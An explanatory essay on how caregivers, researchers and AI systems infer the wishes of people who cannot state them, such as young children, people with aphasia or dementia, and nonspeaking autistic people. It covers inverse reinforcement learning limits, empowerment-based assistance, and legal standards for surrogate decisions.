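# Inferring what users want when they cannot state preferences in ordinary ways

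## Who these users are and why instructions are not enough

The people who cannot state their wishes in ordinary ways are mainly young children, people with aphasia or dementia, and autistic people who speak little or not at all. Someone else has to work out what they want and decide whether to act on it without being quite sure. Parents and nurses do this daily, speech and language therapists train for it, and judges rule on such questions. Engineers who build AI assistants have recently begun to face the same problem.

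### The four groups

Getting a wish granted takes roughly four steps. A person has to form a wish that stays stable long enough to act on, find words, pictures or signs for it, move the mouth or hand to produce them, and then have someone believe that the result means what it appears to mean. The groups differ in which step usually fails.

Young children have trouble with the first two steps. A two-year-old stands at the fridge, points, and says "dat". Her father offers milk, then yoghurt, then cheese, and she pushes each away until he holds up a magnet from the door. She may have wanted the magnet all along, or she may have wanted nothing in particular until his guessing led her to want something.

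Aphasia is the loss of language ability after brain damage, most often a stroke. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of stroke survivors have it. Thought can stay largely intact, so people with aphasia usually know what they want but can't put it into words. One man in the study could not find the word "sugar" and said "coffee" instead, leaving his mother to work out what he meant. A 75-year-old woman who wanted to meet somebody on Wednesday said "Monday". Her error is more dangerous because "Monday" makes sense in the sentence, so a listener has no reason to question it, whereas "coffee" on its own is clearly incomplete and a listener who knows the man will keep guessing.

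The most common forms of dementia damage memory first and speech later, so early on people can still say what they want, but their wishes are less stable. A man says at breakfast that he would love to go to his granddaughter's concert. At four o'clock he refuses to put on his coat and says that nobody told him about any concert. He means both statements, and his family understands both but doesn't know which to act on.

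Nonspeaking people have no speech, or too little reliable speech to communicate by speech alone. *Celebrating AAC (Augmentative and Alternative Communication) Month* (Rosa, 2026) cites an estimate that around 30% of autistic children are "minimally verbal". Some of them also have an intellectual disability, but a lack of speech doesn't show which ones do. Many autistic people have difficulty planning and controlling movements, so they may select something they didn't intend. For example, a girl who wants to go outside reaches for that picture on her tablet but touches the picture of a toilet next to it. Her teacher takes her to the toilet and then writes down that she made a fuss about going.

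The fourth step, being believed, can fail even when the other three succeed. For *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues interviewed nine adults who talk through speech-generating devices. One of them, John, has given major speeches and had people ask him afterwards how the "so called machine" knew what to say. Another, Kadeem, called his bank about a problem, and the agents hung up on him because they mistook his synthetic voice for an AI. The nine had conditions ranging from autism and cerebral palsy to brain-stem stroke, so autistic people are not the only ones who meet this kind of disbelief.

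The devices are a form of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes any means of communicating that supports or replaces speech, such as gestures, facial expressions, picture boards, and text-to-speech apps. Beneteau and colleagues estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of the population use AAC, but one of the two studies behind their estimate counted people who could benefit from AAC, some of whom may not use it.

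### What an assistant does with an instruction

Developers build AI assistants to treat instructions as the main evidence of what a user wants. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, says that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand what people intend and value. Instructions are still ordinarily the clearest signal of those intentions and values.

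OpenAI is also wary of models that go too far beyond users' instructions. Its new Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". If a request is ambiguous, or the user might regret it on reflection, the model should raise the point and leave the decision to the user. Similarly, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and ask the user when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Both documents describe intended behavior, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully live up to its Model Spec.

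This is good advice for a user who can answer the question. The trouble starts when the signal is missing, garbled or second-hand.

A child who points, or a man who turns his face from the spoon, has not given an instruction. Somebody could show the assistant a photograph or a recording, but the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives images, audio and quoted text no authority as instructions unless someone higher in the chain of command delegates it to them. Mowshowitz compared the 2025 and 2026 editions and found that chain fundamentally the same. The rule usefully stops a model from obeying commands that a stranger has hidden in a web page, but it also means that a photograph of a girl's finger on a picture board is, by default, information about the scene and not a request from her. The developer of an AAC app can fix this with one line telling the model to treat selections on the board as the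 user's own words, but only if the developer thinks to add it.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new edition adds a subsection on how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This may help a good deal with someone who writes to the assistant every day, but a person who has never typed a message has no such history, or has one that a caregiver wrote.

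A garbled instruction can be worse than none. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI's example of a misunderstanding is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. That user chose the right words and the model misread them. With the woman who said Monday, a model could read every word correctly and still book the wrong day. Asking her to clarify doesn't always help either. She also said that when she is stuck for a word, her husband asks whether she means, say, chicken. This often works, because recognising a word is easier than finding it. But the question also supplies the answer, and the reply depends on the same impaired language. Some people with aphasia, for example, mix up yes and no.

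Then there is the caregiver who types. Suppose a daughter writes, "Mum wants to cancel her physiotherapy." As far as the software can tell, the user is the daughter. Askell and colleagues separate "principals", whose instructions Claude should follow within limits, from third parties, whose interests count but whose instructions do not, and they sort people by their role in the conversation. So the mother, whose body and whose appointment it is, becomes the third party. Her daughter may be repeating what she said, or interpreting a grimace, or tired of the drive. The sentence on the screen is the same in all three cases. (A child at the keyboard meets a different default: absent other signs, Claude should treat an unknown user as an adult member of the public.)

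### Who may speak for whom

Lawyers and doctors have dealt with relayed wishes for much longer, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Capacity is the legal ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. The man with the concert may have the capacity to choose his lunch but not to sell his house, and he may have more of it at breakfast than in the late afternoon. When someone lacks capacity, a surrogate, or proxy, decides for them, aiming either for what the person would have chosen (substituted judgment) or for what does them the most good (best interests). A daughter who types a message may be her mother's surrogate for medical decisions or for none, and an assistant usually has only her word for this.

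People who cannot give legally valid consent can still agree or refuse through words or behaviour, which is called assent or dissent. A four-year-old who holds out her arm for the nurse is assenting. If a man who lacks capacity will not put on his coat, he is dissenting, and his dissent is evidence about what he wants even if the law lets somebody overrule it.

Authorship is a separate matter, which concerns whether a message expresses the thought of the user, a helper or a machine. If an AI system had turned the one word "coffee" into "Could I have some sugar in my coffee, please?", the sentence would have been right, but the man would have supplied only one of its nine words. If he had wanted a second cup, the sentence would have been fluent and polite but wrong. One of the women whom Beneteau and colleagues interviewed already has a small version of this problem, since her phone's autocorrect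 inserts words that make no sense and her listeners take them as hers. In assisted spelling, where a helper holds the letterboard or supports the speller, families and researchers have disagreed for decades about whose thoughts the messages express.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who infers another person's wishes can attribute a wish the person does not have or miss one they do have. John, who gave the speech, named a greatest fear about AI for people who need AAC that covers both mistakes. He feared that it would "produce something we would not say" and that it would strengthen the prejudice that AAC users are not the ones expressing their thoughts. People who hold that prejudice will dismiss things he did say.

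False attributions and missed wishes both harm mainly the person, but in different ways. After a false attribution, they eat the wrong meal, undergo a treatment they would have refused, or find an opinion circulating under their name. Others who relied on the message can get hurt too. A missed wish means untreated pain or an afternoon in front of the wrong television channel, or years of these. Jace Pooley, who types to communicate and whom Rosa quotes, writes that life is "pretty lousy when you're left out, constantly underestimated". A missed wish does the helper little harm and may even save them time. It also leaves no trace, whereas someone may later dispute a false message.

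Guarding against one error tends to invite the other. Let *p* be the probability that the person has the wish, *A* the cost of acting on it if they do not, and *M* the cost of ignoring it if they do. Acting is the better bet when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, which is to say when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If leaving a thirsty man without water is nine times as bad as bringing him a glass he does not want, a one-in-ten chance that he is thirsty is reason enough to fetch it. If he seems to want to give his house to his nephew, and a wrongful transfer is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, whoever acts for him should be at least 99% sure before transferring it. No single standard of proof therefore suits every wish, and choosing one, strict or lenient, means choosing which error to make more often. The people who estimate the harms *A* and *M* are seldom the people who suffer them, and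 the formula does not help estimate *p*, the probability that the guess is right.

### Why checking is hard

Checking estimates of *p* requires ground truth, an independent fact to compare them with. Most users of an assistant provide it by complaining when the assistant gets something wrong. These users cannot easily confirm or correct a guess, for the same reason that someone had to guess what they wanted in the first place.

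Researchers can check their understanding with some AAC users, but it takes time and effort. Beneteau and colleagues sent their questions ahead, waited up to seven minutes for a single reply, and then sent each participant a summary of the interview to correct or add to. Seven of the nine responded. But all nine could read and write and operated their own devices. People who cannot do these things are mostly absent from interview studies for that reason, yet their wishes are the ones others most need to infer.

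Not every confirmation shows that a guess about what the user wants was right. A child who eats the yoghurt may have wanted it or may have given up. If the child's mother made the guess, her vouching for it adds no evidence, and software trained on her labels will at best learn to reproduce her judgments.

Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for the user's own answer about what they want. Theorists assume that people act more or less to get what they want, and infer those wants from behaviour. Lawyers and ethicists rely on procedures that settle who decides and by what standard, but a decision can meet every procedural test and still not be what the person wanted. Experimenters have firmer substitutes. In a preference assessment, they offer items repeatedly and count what the person approaches or chooses. In a message-passing test, they show the user something the helper has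 not seen, so they know what a genuine message from the user would have to contain.

In prediction studies, researchers ask adults who can still state their preferences which treatments they would want in an imagined illness. They then measure how often a relative, or an algorithm called a patient preference predictor, chooses the same ones. This gives clear figures, but only for people who are well when asked. Researchers testing AI that completes or rebuilds messages often compare the output with a sentence fixed in advance or ask the user to judge it. Those who build systems to read sounds, movements or brain signals frequently rely on a caregiver's label. Observers in homes and care settings see the most realistic situations but have the least firm evidence of what the person wants. They watch what happens next, such as whether a child settles or keeps pointing, or whether a man who has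 been helped into his coat goes out or sits down again.

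## What theory says about reading wants from behaviour

A person who cannot say what they want still reaches, looks, pushes things away and walks off. Theorists treat such acts as evidence of how much the person values each outcome, and ask when the evidence is good enough to recover those values. Their standard tool is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives every outcome a number, and a machine learns to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it.

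Working back requires a model of how values lead to actions. In the simplest model people always do what is best for them, but then someone who wants juice could never touch tea by mistake. The most popular model that leaves room for slips is Boltzmann choice, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*β Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*β Q*(*s*, *a*′)).

*P*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in situation *s*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is what that action is worth to them, including its later consequences, and exp is the exponential function. The sum in the denominator runs over every action *a*′ open to them, so the probabilities add up to one. The constant *β* measures how reliably they act on their values. When *β* is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

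### Juice or tea

Suppose a user's tablet shows tea on the left and juice on the right, and in ten trials she touches juice eight times. Assume people pick what they prefer 80% of the time. If she prefers juice, the probability of her exact sequence of touches is 0.8⁸ × 0.2². If she prefers tea, it is 0.2⁸ × 0.8². The first probability is 4⁶, or 4,096, times the second, so an observer who started with no opinion should now be more than 99.9% sure that she prefers juice.

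Now suppose a motor impairment sends 80% of her touches to the right, whatever the tablet shows there. Her run then has the same probability whether she loves juice or hates it, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. A thousand more trials with the same layout would only measure her rightward bias more precisely.

Swapping the pictures separates the two explanations. With juice on the left, about eight touches in ten should land on the left if the person prefers juice, and about eight in ten on the right if the arm explains the touches. If eight of the next ten land on the left, that result is 4,096 times as likely under the preference explanation as under the arm explanation. Staff who use paired-choice procedures, which offer two items at a time, can swap sides for this reason.

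She may have both a preference and a pull toward one side. Suppose she touches juice nine times in ten when it is on the right and six times in ten when it is on the left. The odds for juice are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If the pull multiplies the odds of a right-hand touch by some fixed factor, it raised the odds for juice when juice was on the right and lowered them by the same factor when it was on the left. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root cancels the pull and leaves about 3.7 to 1, or 79% for juice. With ten trials a side, this is a rough estimate.

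The 79% does not show how much she would mind getting tea, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on *β* times the difference in value. A mild preference with a steady hand therefore produces the same touches as a strong preference with an erratic one. Swapping sides helps only because the observer already suspected that her arm was affecting which picture she touched. It would not reveal that a user touches a picture to send it away, as the two-year-old at the fridge pushed away the milk. If she uses the tablet that way, eight touches on juice mean that she wants tea, whichever side the juice is on.

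### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of watching can rule out such readings. They model a person as two parts: a reward function, which gives the person's values, and a "planner", which turns those values into action and includes any forgetfulness, habits and slips. Together these produce a policy, the complete rule for what the person does in every situation. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume it already knows the whole policy and exactly how the environment works, so it only has to split the policy back into planner and values.

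The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. The pair fits the behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour is compatible with the woman loving juice, hating it or caring about nothing. An assistant can't avoid this problem by being cautious, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could.

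An obvious reply is that these explanations are silly, and that a sensible observer would prefer the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. Several absurd ones are hardly longer. In one, the woman values nothing and simply behaves as she does. In another, she is perfectly rational, and what she values is doing exactly what she does in each situation. A sensible explanation has to add facts, such as how strongly her arm pulls and which of her touches were slips, so it should be longer. (They argue for this last step and do not prove it.)

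Every sensible explanation of a woman's behaviour also has a mirror image that predicts the same behaviour, in which all her values are reversed and her planner always picks what it rates worst. The reversal takes very little extra code, so we cannot use simplicity to tell whether she touches things because she wants them or because she wants them gone. This argument depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which such small changes need little code.

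They propose that the observer add what they call normative assumptions, about what people tend to value and what counts as a mistake. They reason that people must share such assumptions because they often agree about what someone else wants. But agreement protects less against error when the assumption itself is in doubt. Two teachers who both assume that children touch what they want will agree, wrongly, that the girl who hit the toilet picture while aiming for "outside" wanted the toilet.

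Knowing the planner would not be enough to identify the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out an older result that even an ideal observer of a Boltzmann-style chooser can only narrow the rewards down to a large family of alternatives. Suppose a man walks through the blue door to the kitchen every morning and has coffee there. Perhaps he just likes the coffee, or perhaps, on top of whatever he feels about coffee, he enjoys going through the door and dislikes coming back by the same amount. Both total rewards are the same, so he behaves the same way until someone alters the building so that the blue door leads to the garden. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to a constant. Swapping the pictures follows the same logic.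 The method works if the observer has the right planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann show nobody can infer from behaviour.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes two possible worlds that produce the same record of a person's past but in which the person wants different things. Any method that uses only the record must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the record is. An observer could tell the worlds apart with reliable statements of preference, interventions, or well-founded assumptions about which worlds are possible. If the person cannot state their preferences, only interventions and assumptions are left.

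Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, worked out what interventions can do in one simple model. A simulated user chooses repeatedly among options and learns from the outcomes, but may misperceive them. For example, if a woman notices only half of the occasions when an activity goes well, an activity that goes well 80% of the time seems to her to go well 40% of the time. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased woman whose true rate is 40%. Several classifiers trained on the choices alone distinguished biased from unbiased users with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

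Here the distortion is in how the user experiences results, not in the arm, but the remedy is similar. The observer changes something and watches how the user responds. If users discount bad news about an option they already believe in, the observer can make that option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users give up on it, while biased ones carry on. In simulations, the two types became clearly distinguishable after 16 rounds when the observer forced the choices and after 27 when users chose freely. The test is useless for the woman who misses half her good outcomes, because she has no good outcomes to miss when the activity keeps failing. If a speech device failed to respond 16 times in a row, its user might well learn to stop using it. Biechy and colleagues themselves call that many consecutive failures far too disruptive for real use, and they want fabricated outcomes prohibited.

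### What a wrong model costs

An observer has to assume something about how people err, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how bad a wrong assumption can be. They used simulated people because nobody knows the true values of real ones. Each simulated person acted in a small artificial world and had known values and a known flaw, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control. An observer then inferred the values from the behaviour. When it treated a systematically biased person as a Boltzmann chooser, the result could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

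The juice example shows how that can happen. Chan and colleagues score an observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the truth, so lower is better. An observer who ignores the touches and stays at 50% scores 0.69 whatever the woman wants. One who sees eight right-hand touches and wrongly assumes her arm is steady gives juice a probability of 4,096 in 4,097. The loss is then almost zero if she wants juice, but 8.3 if she wants tea. When the touches carry no information, the two cases are equally likely, so the average loss is about 4.2, six times the loss from ignoring the touches.

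An observer that assumed the right type of flaw but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. So it would help to know that a user's arm pulls to one side, even without knowing how hard.

Some flaws even made people's wants easier to infer, provided the observer modelled those flaws correctly. In a driving simulation where each driver had one of four possible sets of values, the observer learned roughly half of what there was to learn about those values from drivers who planned three steps ahead, and almost nothing from drivers who planned seven. The far-sighted drivers behaved much the same way whatever they wanted, while some of the short-sighted ones drove off the road to overtake.

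Two papers from 2022 asked which errors an observer can make and still infer what a person wants, and their answers sound opposed. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first circulated in December 2022, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked when an observer with a wrong model still recovers exactly the right best actions. An observer using the Boltzmann model does so as long as the person's best action remains their most likely one. The observer can therefore still find out which drink she prefers if a pull cuts touches on the preferred picture from 80% to 60%, but not if it makes her more likely to touch the other picture. To rank everything a person might do, the observer can be wrong only about *β*. An observer using the model in which people always act optimally has no room for error.

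None of the standard models is reliable if it is wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future or what their actions lead to. What actions lead to is hard to get right here, because a child who has not yet learned that touching the picture of a cup brings a drink isn't asking for a drink when she touches it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured the size of the error instead of asking whether the inferred values were exactly right. They also found a bad case, in which a person's behaviour can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still make the inferred values badly wrong. To construct it, they had to alter the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the values is at most a constant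 times the error in the model, so every improvement in the model lowers that limit. Roughly, the condition is that making chocolate more attractive never turns a chocolate lover towards vanilla. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a nearly correct model will presumably give a nearly correct answer, so the two papers differ mostly in what they count as failure. Neither overturns the impossibility proof. Hong and colleagues assume from the start that the right model would identify the values uniquely.

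An observer can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. A man who has not noticed things on his left since his stroke takes the blue jumper on his right, and his wife concludes that he prefers blue. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found that the damage from such mistakes varies widely. In the most extreme case, the observer mistakes what the person did for the worst possible expression of what they want, and so updates towards believing they want the opposite. For someone who communicates with a picture board, the choice set is the pictures someone else put on it. If there is no picture for pain, a person in pain may point to "bed" as the closest option.

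Young children and new device users are harder to read because they are still learning how to get what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied learners whose average shortfall against the best choice shrinks towards zero with practice. In general, an observer can recover only what such a learner likes best in each situation. If a girl settles on juice after a month of trying everything, an observer can infer that she likes juice best, but not whether she prefers water or tea. Stronger guarantees are possible if the learner is a Boltzmann chooser, but a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know exactly what each action is worth, which a learner doesn't know.

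### Tuning the interface without knowing the goal

If values are so hard to recover, an assistant might try to help without them, for example by making the user's own signals work better. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) consider a person who controls a machine through signals, such as muscle activity or hand shapes, that nobody has yet mapped to actions. The person cannot label the signals or rate the results, and the designers don't know what task the person has in mind. The idea is that people give less erratic commands when an interface suits them, just as they type less erratically on a familiar keyboard than on one with the letters scrambled.

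They turn the idea into a score based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*x*; (*s*, *s*′)) = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | *s*, *s*′).

*x* is the user's command, *s* is the situation before it and *s*′ is the situation after. *H*(*x*) measures how varied the commands are overall, and *H*(*x* | *s*, *s*′) measures how uncertain the command remains once both situations are known. The score is high when the user gives many different commands and each goes with a particular effect. The system starts with a random mapping from commands to actions, lets the user try to do something, computes the score, and adjusts the mapping to raise it.

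The researchers first checked the score on about 540,000 recorded time steps from earlier studies, which had measured how well people typed by eye gaze, steered a simulated robot arm or played a video game. In four of five domains the score predicted success, with an average rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Twelve participants then steered a cursor with a mouse whose direction the system had rotated by a random angle. In under 30 minutes the system learned mappings that brought participants to the target much faster than random mappings did, and here the score and success correlated at 0.87. In the last test, the first author used hand gestures to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. After 200 rounds he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed.

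These are good results for a method that receives no labels, but in the mouse study the system tended to settle on either the normal mapping or one rotated by 180 degrees. The rotated mapping, in which the user moves left to go right, is consistent, and most people can get used to it. The score does not distinguish a mapping from its reverse, much as the observer in the impossibility proof cannot distinguish values from their mirror image. This hardly matters for a cursor, but it would matter a great deal if the two commands meant yes and no and the user could not adapt.

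The score also does not show that a command was intended. If tea is always on the left and juice on the right, the woman whose arm sends 80% of her touches to the right scores 0.72 bits, because each touch reliably produces the drink on that side. She would get the same score if she preferred juice and chose it 80% of the time.

Designers must also decide how far ahead to look for effects. In one set of game data, the score at first tended to be lower when players did better, because an assistant had prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. Reddy and colleagues fixed this by measuring the player's influence on the end of each round instead of the next moment. They noticed the problem because they could compare the score with the true results, which would be impossible for a user whose goals nobody knows. The largest interface they trained had only eight adjustable numbers,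 and they left people who are completely locked in, unable to move or speak, to future work.

### Widening a person's options

A second way to help without inferring goals is to increase what the person can bring about, which researchers call empowerment. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed this as an alternative to guessing a person's goal when there are many candidates. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made it practical in more complicated settings, using an assistant that maximises the mutual information between the person's current actions and later situations. An assistant that moves a chair out of a wheelchair's path scores well, because turning left and turning right then lead to different places.

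They proved that, over a long enough horizon, raising this quantity also raises a guaranteed minimum for how well people do on average by their own standards. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible situations, that every situation is reachable, and that people are Boltzmann choosers. The assistant needs no model of what the person wants, but the guarantee still depends on the person's actions following their wants.

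In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the assistant worked only with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91, against 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the partner's rewards. In the other two kitchens, the random and reward-inferring assistants scored about the same.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to complete code for as long as the next stretch was predictable and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a test with 18 participants, 78% preferred it to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. A communication aid might follow the same rule, writing "I would like to meet her on" and leaving the day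 to the user. But the programmers could recognise and reject a bad suggestion at once, which a person with aphasia may be unable to do. A model's predictions are also based on what other people have written, so it is most likely to finish a sentence wrongly for someone whose wishes are unusual.

Myers and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that people often want things that reduce their options. Having a child leaves a couple less able to travel, but a couple who want a child would not want an assistant to prevent it. The objection is at least as strong for a man with dementia who wants to sit in the same chair every afternoon, or an autistic girl who wants the same lunch each day, because they may not want to be offered anything else.

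Another objection is that helping one person can leave others with less control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated grid worlds and trained the assistant to help only the user. The worlds were split among four versions of the assistant with different powers. An empowering assistant left the bystander with less control than a randomly acting one did in 27% to 56% of worlds, depending on the version, compared with 49% to 96% for an assistant that inferred the user's goal. The difference was clear only for the more powerful versions. The 96% came from a version that could freeze the bystander in place, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference.

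In a care setting, the bystander may be the person who needs help. If a daughter types and the software treats her as the user, the assistant ignores her mother's control. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise both people's control, weighted equally. The bystander gained in 52% of the worlds where the original assistant had done harm, but the user did worse. They found no ground truth for how much weight each person should get.

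## The standards for deciding on another person's behalf

Families, doctors and judges have to make decisions for another person before they can be certain what that person wants. They may be deciding whether an old woman has an operation, moves into a care home or gets chicken for lunch. Lawyers and ethicists have developed three main standards for making such decisions, and these can lead to different choices even on something as small as lunch.

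Imagine a woman called Ruth who has fairly advanced dementia. For forty years she was a strict vegetarian because she thought it wrong to kill animals for food. Now she lives in a care home, where she takes her neighbour's chicken, eats it with obvious pleasure and pushes her lentils away. When her son reminds her that she is a vegetarian, she seems not to remember and keeps eating.

### Three standards and one plate of chicken

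Under substituted judgment, Ruth's son has to make the choice she would have made if she had capacity. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes this as the instruction American surrogates receive for medical decisions, whether the patient chose them or they were selected under a state's ranking of relatives. This standard seems to settle Ruth's case, because she would be horrified by the chicken if her memory and reason were restored.

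But her son could also ask what the earlier Ruth would have wanted once she had forgotten her principles and lentils made her miserable. She might have told him to let her have the chicken by then, without being any less of a vegetarian. If they never talked about it, he has to guess, and relatives asked to predict treatment wishes are right only about two-thirds of the time.

England and Wales use the best interests standard. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, whoever decides for Ruth must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. They must also consult the people who care for her, where practicable. The Act does not rank these considerations, so two conscientious people could follow every step and reach different decisions about what to serve her. Her son can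 cite her forty years of conviction, and the staff can cite her appetite. If she is losing weight, concern for her health may decide the matter in favour of whatever she will eat.

Under supported decision-making, the first question is whether Ruth can decide with help. De Sabbata (2020), in *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention*, notes that a quieter room or a simpler explanation sometimes brings out a wish that a person with dementia had seemed unable to form. So someone Ruth trusts might sit down with her at her best time of day, show her both plates, tell her that one is chicken and that she didn't eat animals in the past, and wait for her to choose. If she takes the chicken, this approach treats that as her own decision.

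It is unclear what she understands by "chicken". She may no longer connect the word with a bird and may just want the warm brown food with gravy. Staff can partly test this by offering a soya cutlet with the same gravy. If she eats it just as happily, the disagreement is resolved, as long as nobody tells her it is chicken.

### The earlier self and the present one

If only real chicken will do, the son has to choose between what his mother believed and what she now enjoys. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for the earlier self in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, which are in having good experiences such as a warm bath or a tasty meal, from critical interests, which are in living the kind of life one thinks good. Critical interests can go unmet without the person feeling anything.

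Dworkin thought that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around their own sense of what is important. Someone with advanced dementia can no longer do this, so in his view the decisions she made before losing that ability remain in force. He called this precedent autonomy. His main example was Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that she had signed a document years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He concluded that giving her such treatment would violate her autonomy, although he accepted that other people might have their own reasons for being unable to let her die.

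Ruth's vegetarianism is a clear critical interest, so on Dworkin's view her son should take the chicken away. Honouring Margo's document might take only one decision, but to honour Ruth's principles he would have to keep taking food from a woman who protests and cannot understand why.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, responded to Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that many people live from day to day, without an overall plan for their lives that dementia could disrupt, and that healthy people are bad at imagining life with dementia. People with capacity can also change their minds after signing a document, but Dworkin's rule holds people with dementia to what they signed just when they find out what the condition is like. She wanted decisions to rest mainly on the patient's present experience and welfare.

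Some of this fits Ruth badly. She did have a design for her life, and her reason for refusing chicken was never that she expected it to taste bad, so enjoying it now doesn't suggest she was mistaken. Dresser's point about changing one's mind is stronger here, because Ruth committed herself to a way of eating without committing to have somebody enforce it after she had forgotten her reasons.

Dresser also raised the possibility that dementia breaks so many psychological ties that the earlier person has no more authority over the present one than a stranger would. But if the earlier Ruth were a stranger, it would be hard to explain why her savings should pay for the present Ruth's care.

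In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepted Dworkin's emphasis on values but denied that dementia destroys them as early as he thought. She argued that people can value something without remembering their lives or seeing them as a whole, as long as they think it worth wanting and would regard ceasing to want it as a mistake or a loss. One of her examples is a man with Alzheimer's disease who did poorly on cognitive tests but was proud to be helping with a researcher's project. Someone like him still has his own values, though he may need others to work out how to act on them.

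On this view, Ruth's reaching for the chicken doesn't settle much, because it may be only a desire. If she still gets upset when a nurse swats a wasp, she may care about animals as much as ever but no longer connect the meat on her plate with an animal. A son who makes that connection for her is then serving her present values. But if she has come to care about eating what everyone else at the table eats, that is also a value, and it favours giving her the chicken. Jaworska's argument does not affect Dworkin's conclusion about people who can no longer value anything.

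Her test depends on facts that Ruth's son and the staff can look for, which makes it more useful than a general rule in favour of either self. It is still hard to apply to someone who says little, because a value and a strong desire can produce the same behaviour. If they find no sign that Ruth still cares about animals, she should probably get the chicken. She would miss it every day if they refused, and nobody knows whether she wanted her principles enforced in spite of that.

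### Will and preferences in the UN convention

Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska disagree about how to decide for Ruth, but all three have someone else make the decision. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in force since 2008, challenges that approach. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others", and states must give them the support they need to use it. Measures relating to its use must respect their rights, will and preferences.

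The UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted this radically in General Comment No. 1 (2014). De Sabbata explains that the committee wants countries to stop making the power to decide depend on mental ability. That rules out even tests like the English one, which asks whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. The committee also rejects substitute decision-making, which it defines as removing someone's legal capacity even for a single decision, appointing a representative against their will, or deciding by their "objective best interests".

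For people who cannot communicate what they want however much support they get, the committee replaces the best interests standard with the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Supporters infer this from the person's behaviour, earlier statements and circumstances, and look for the choice closest to what the person would want.

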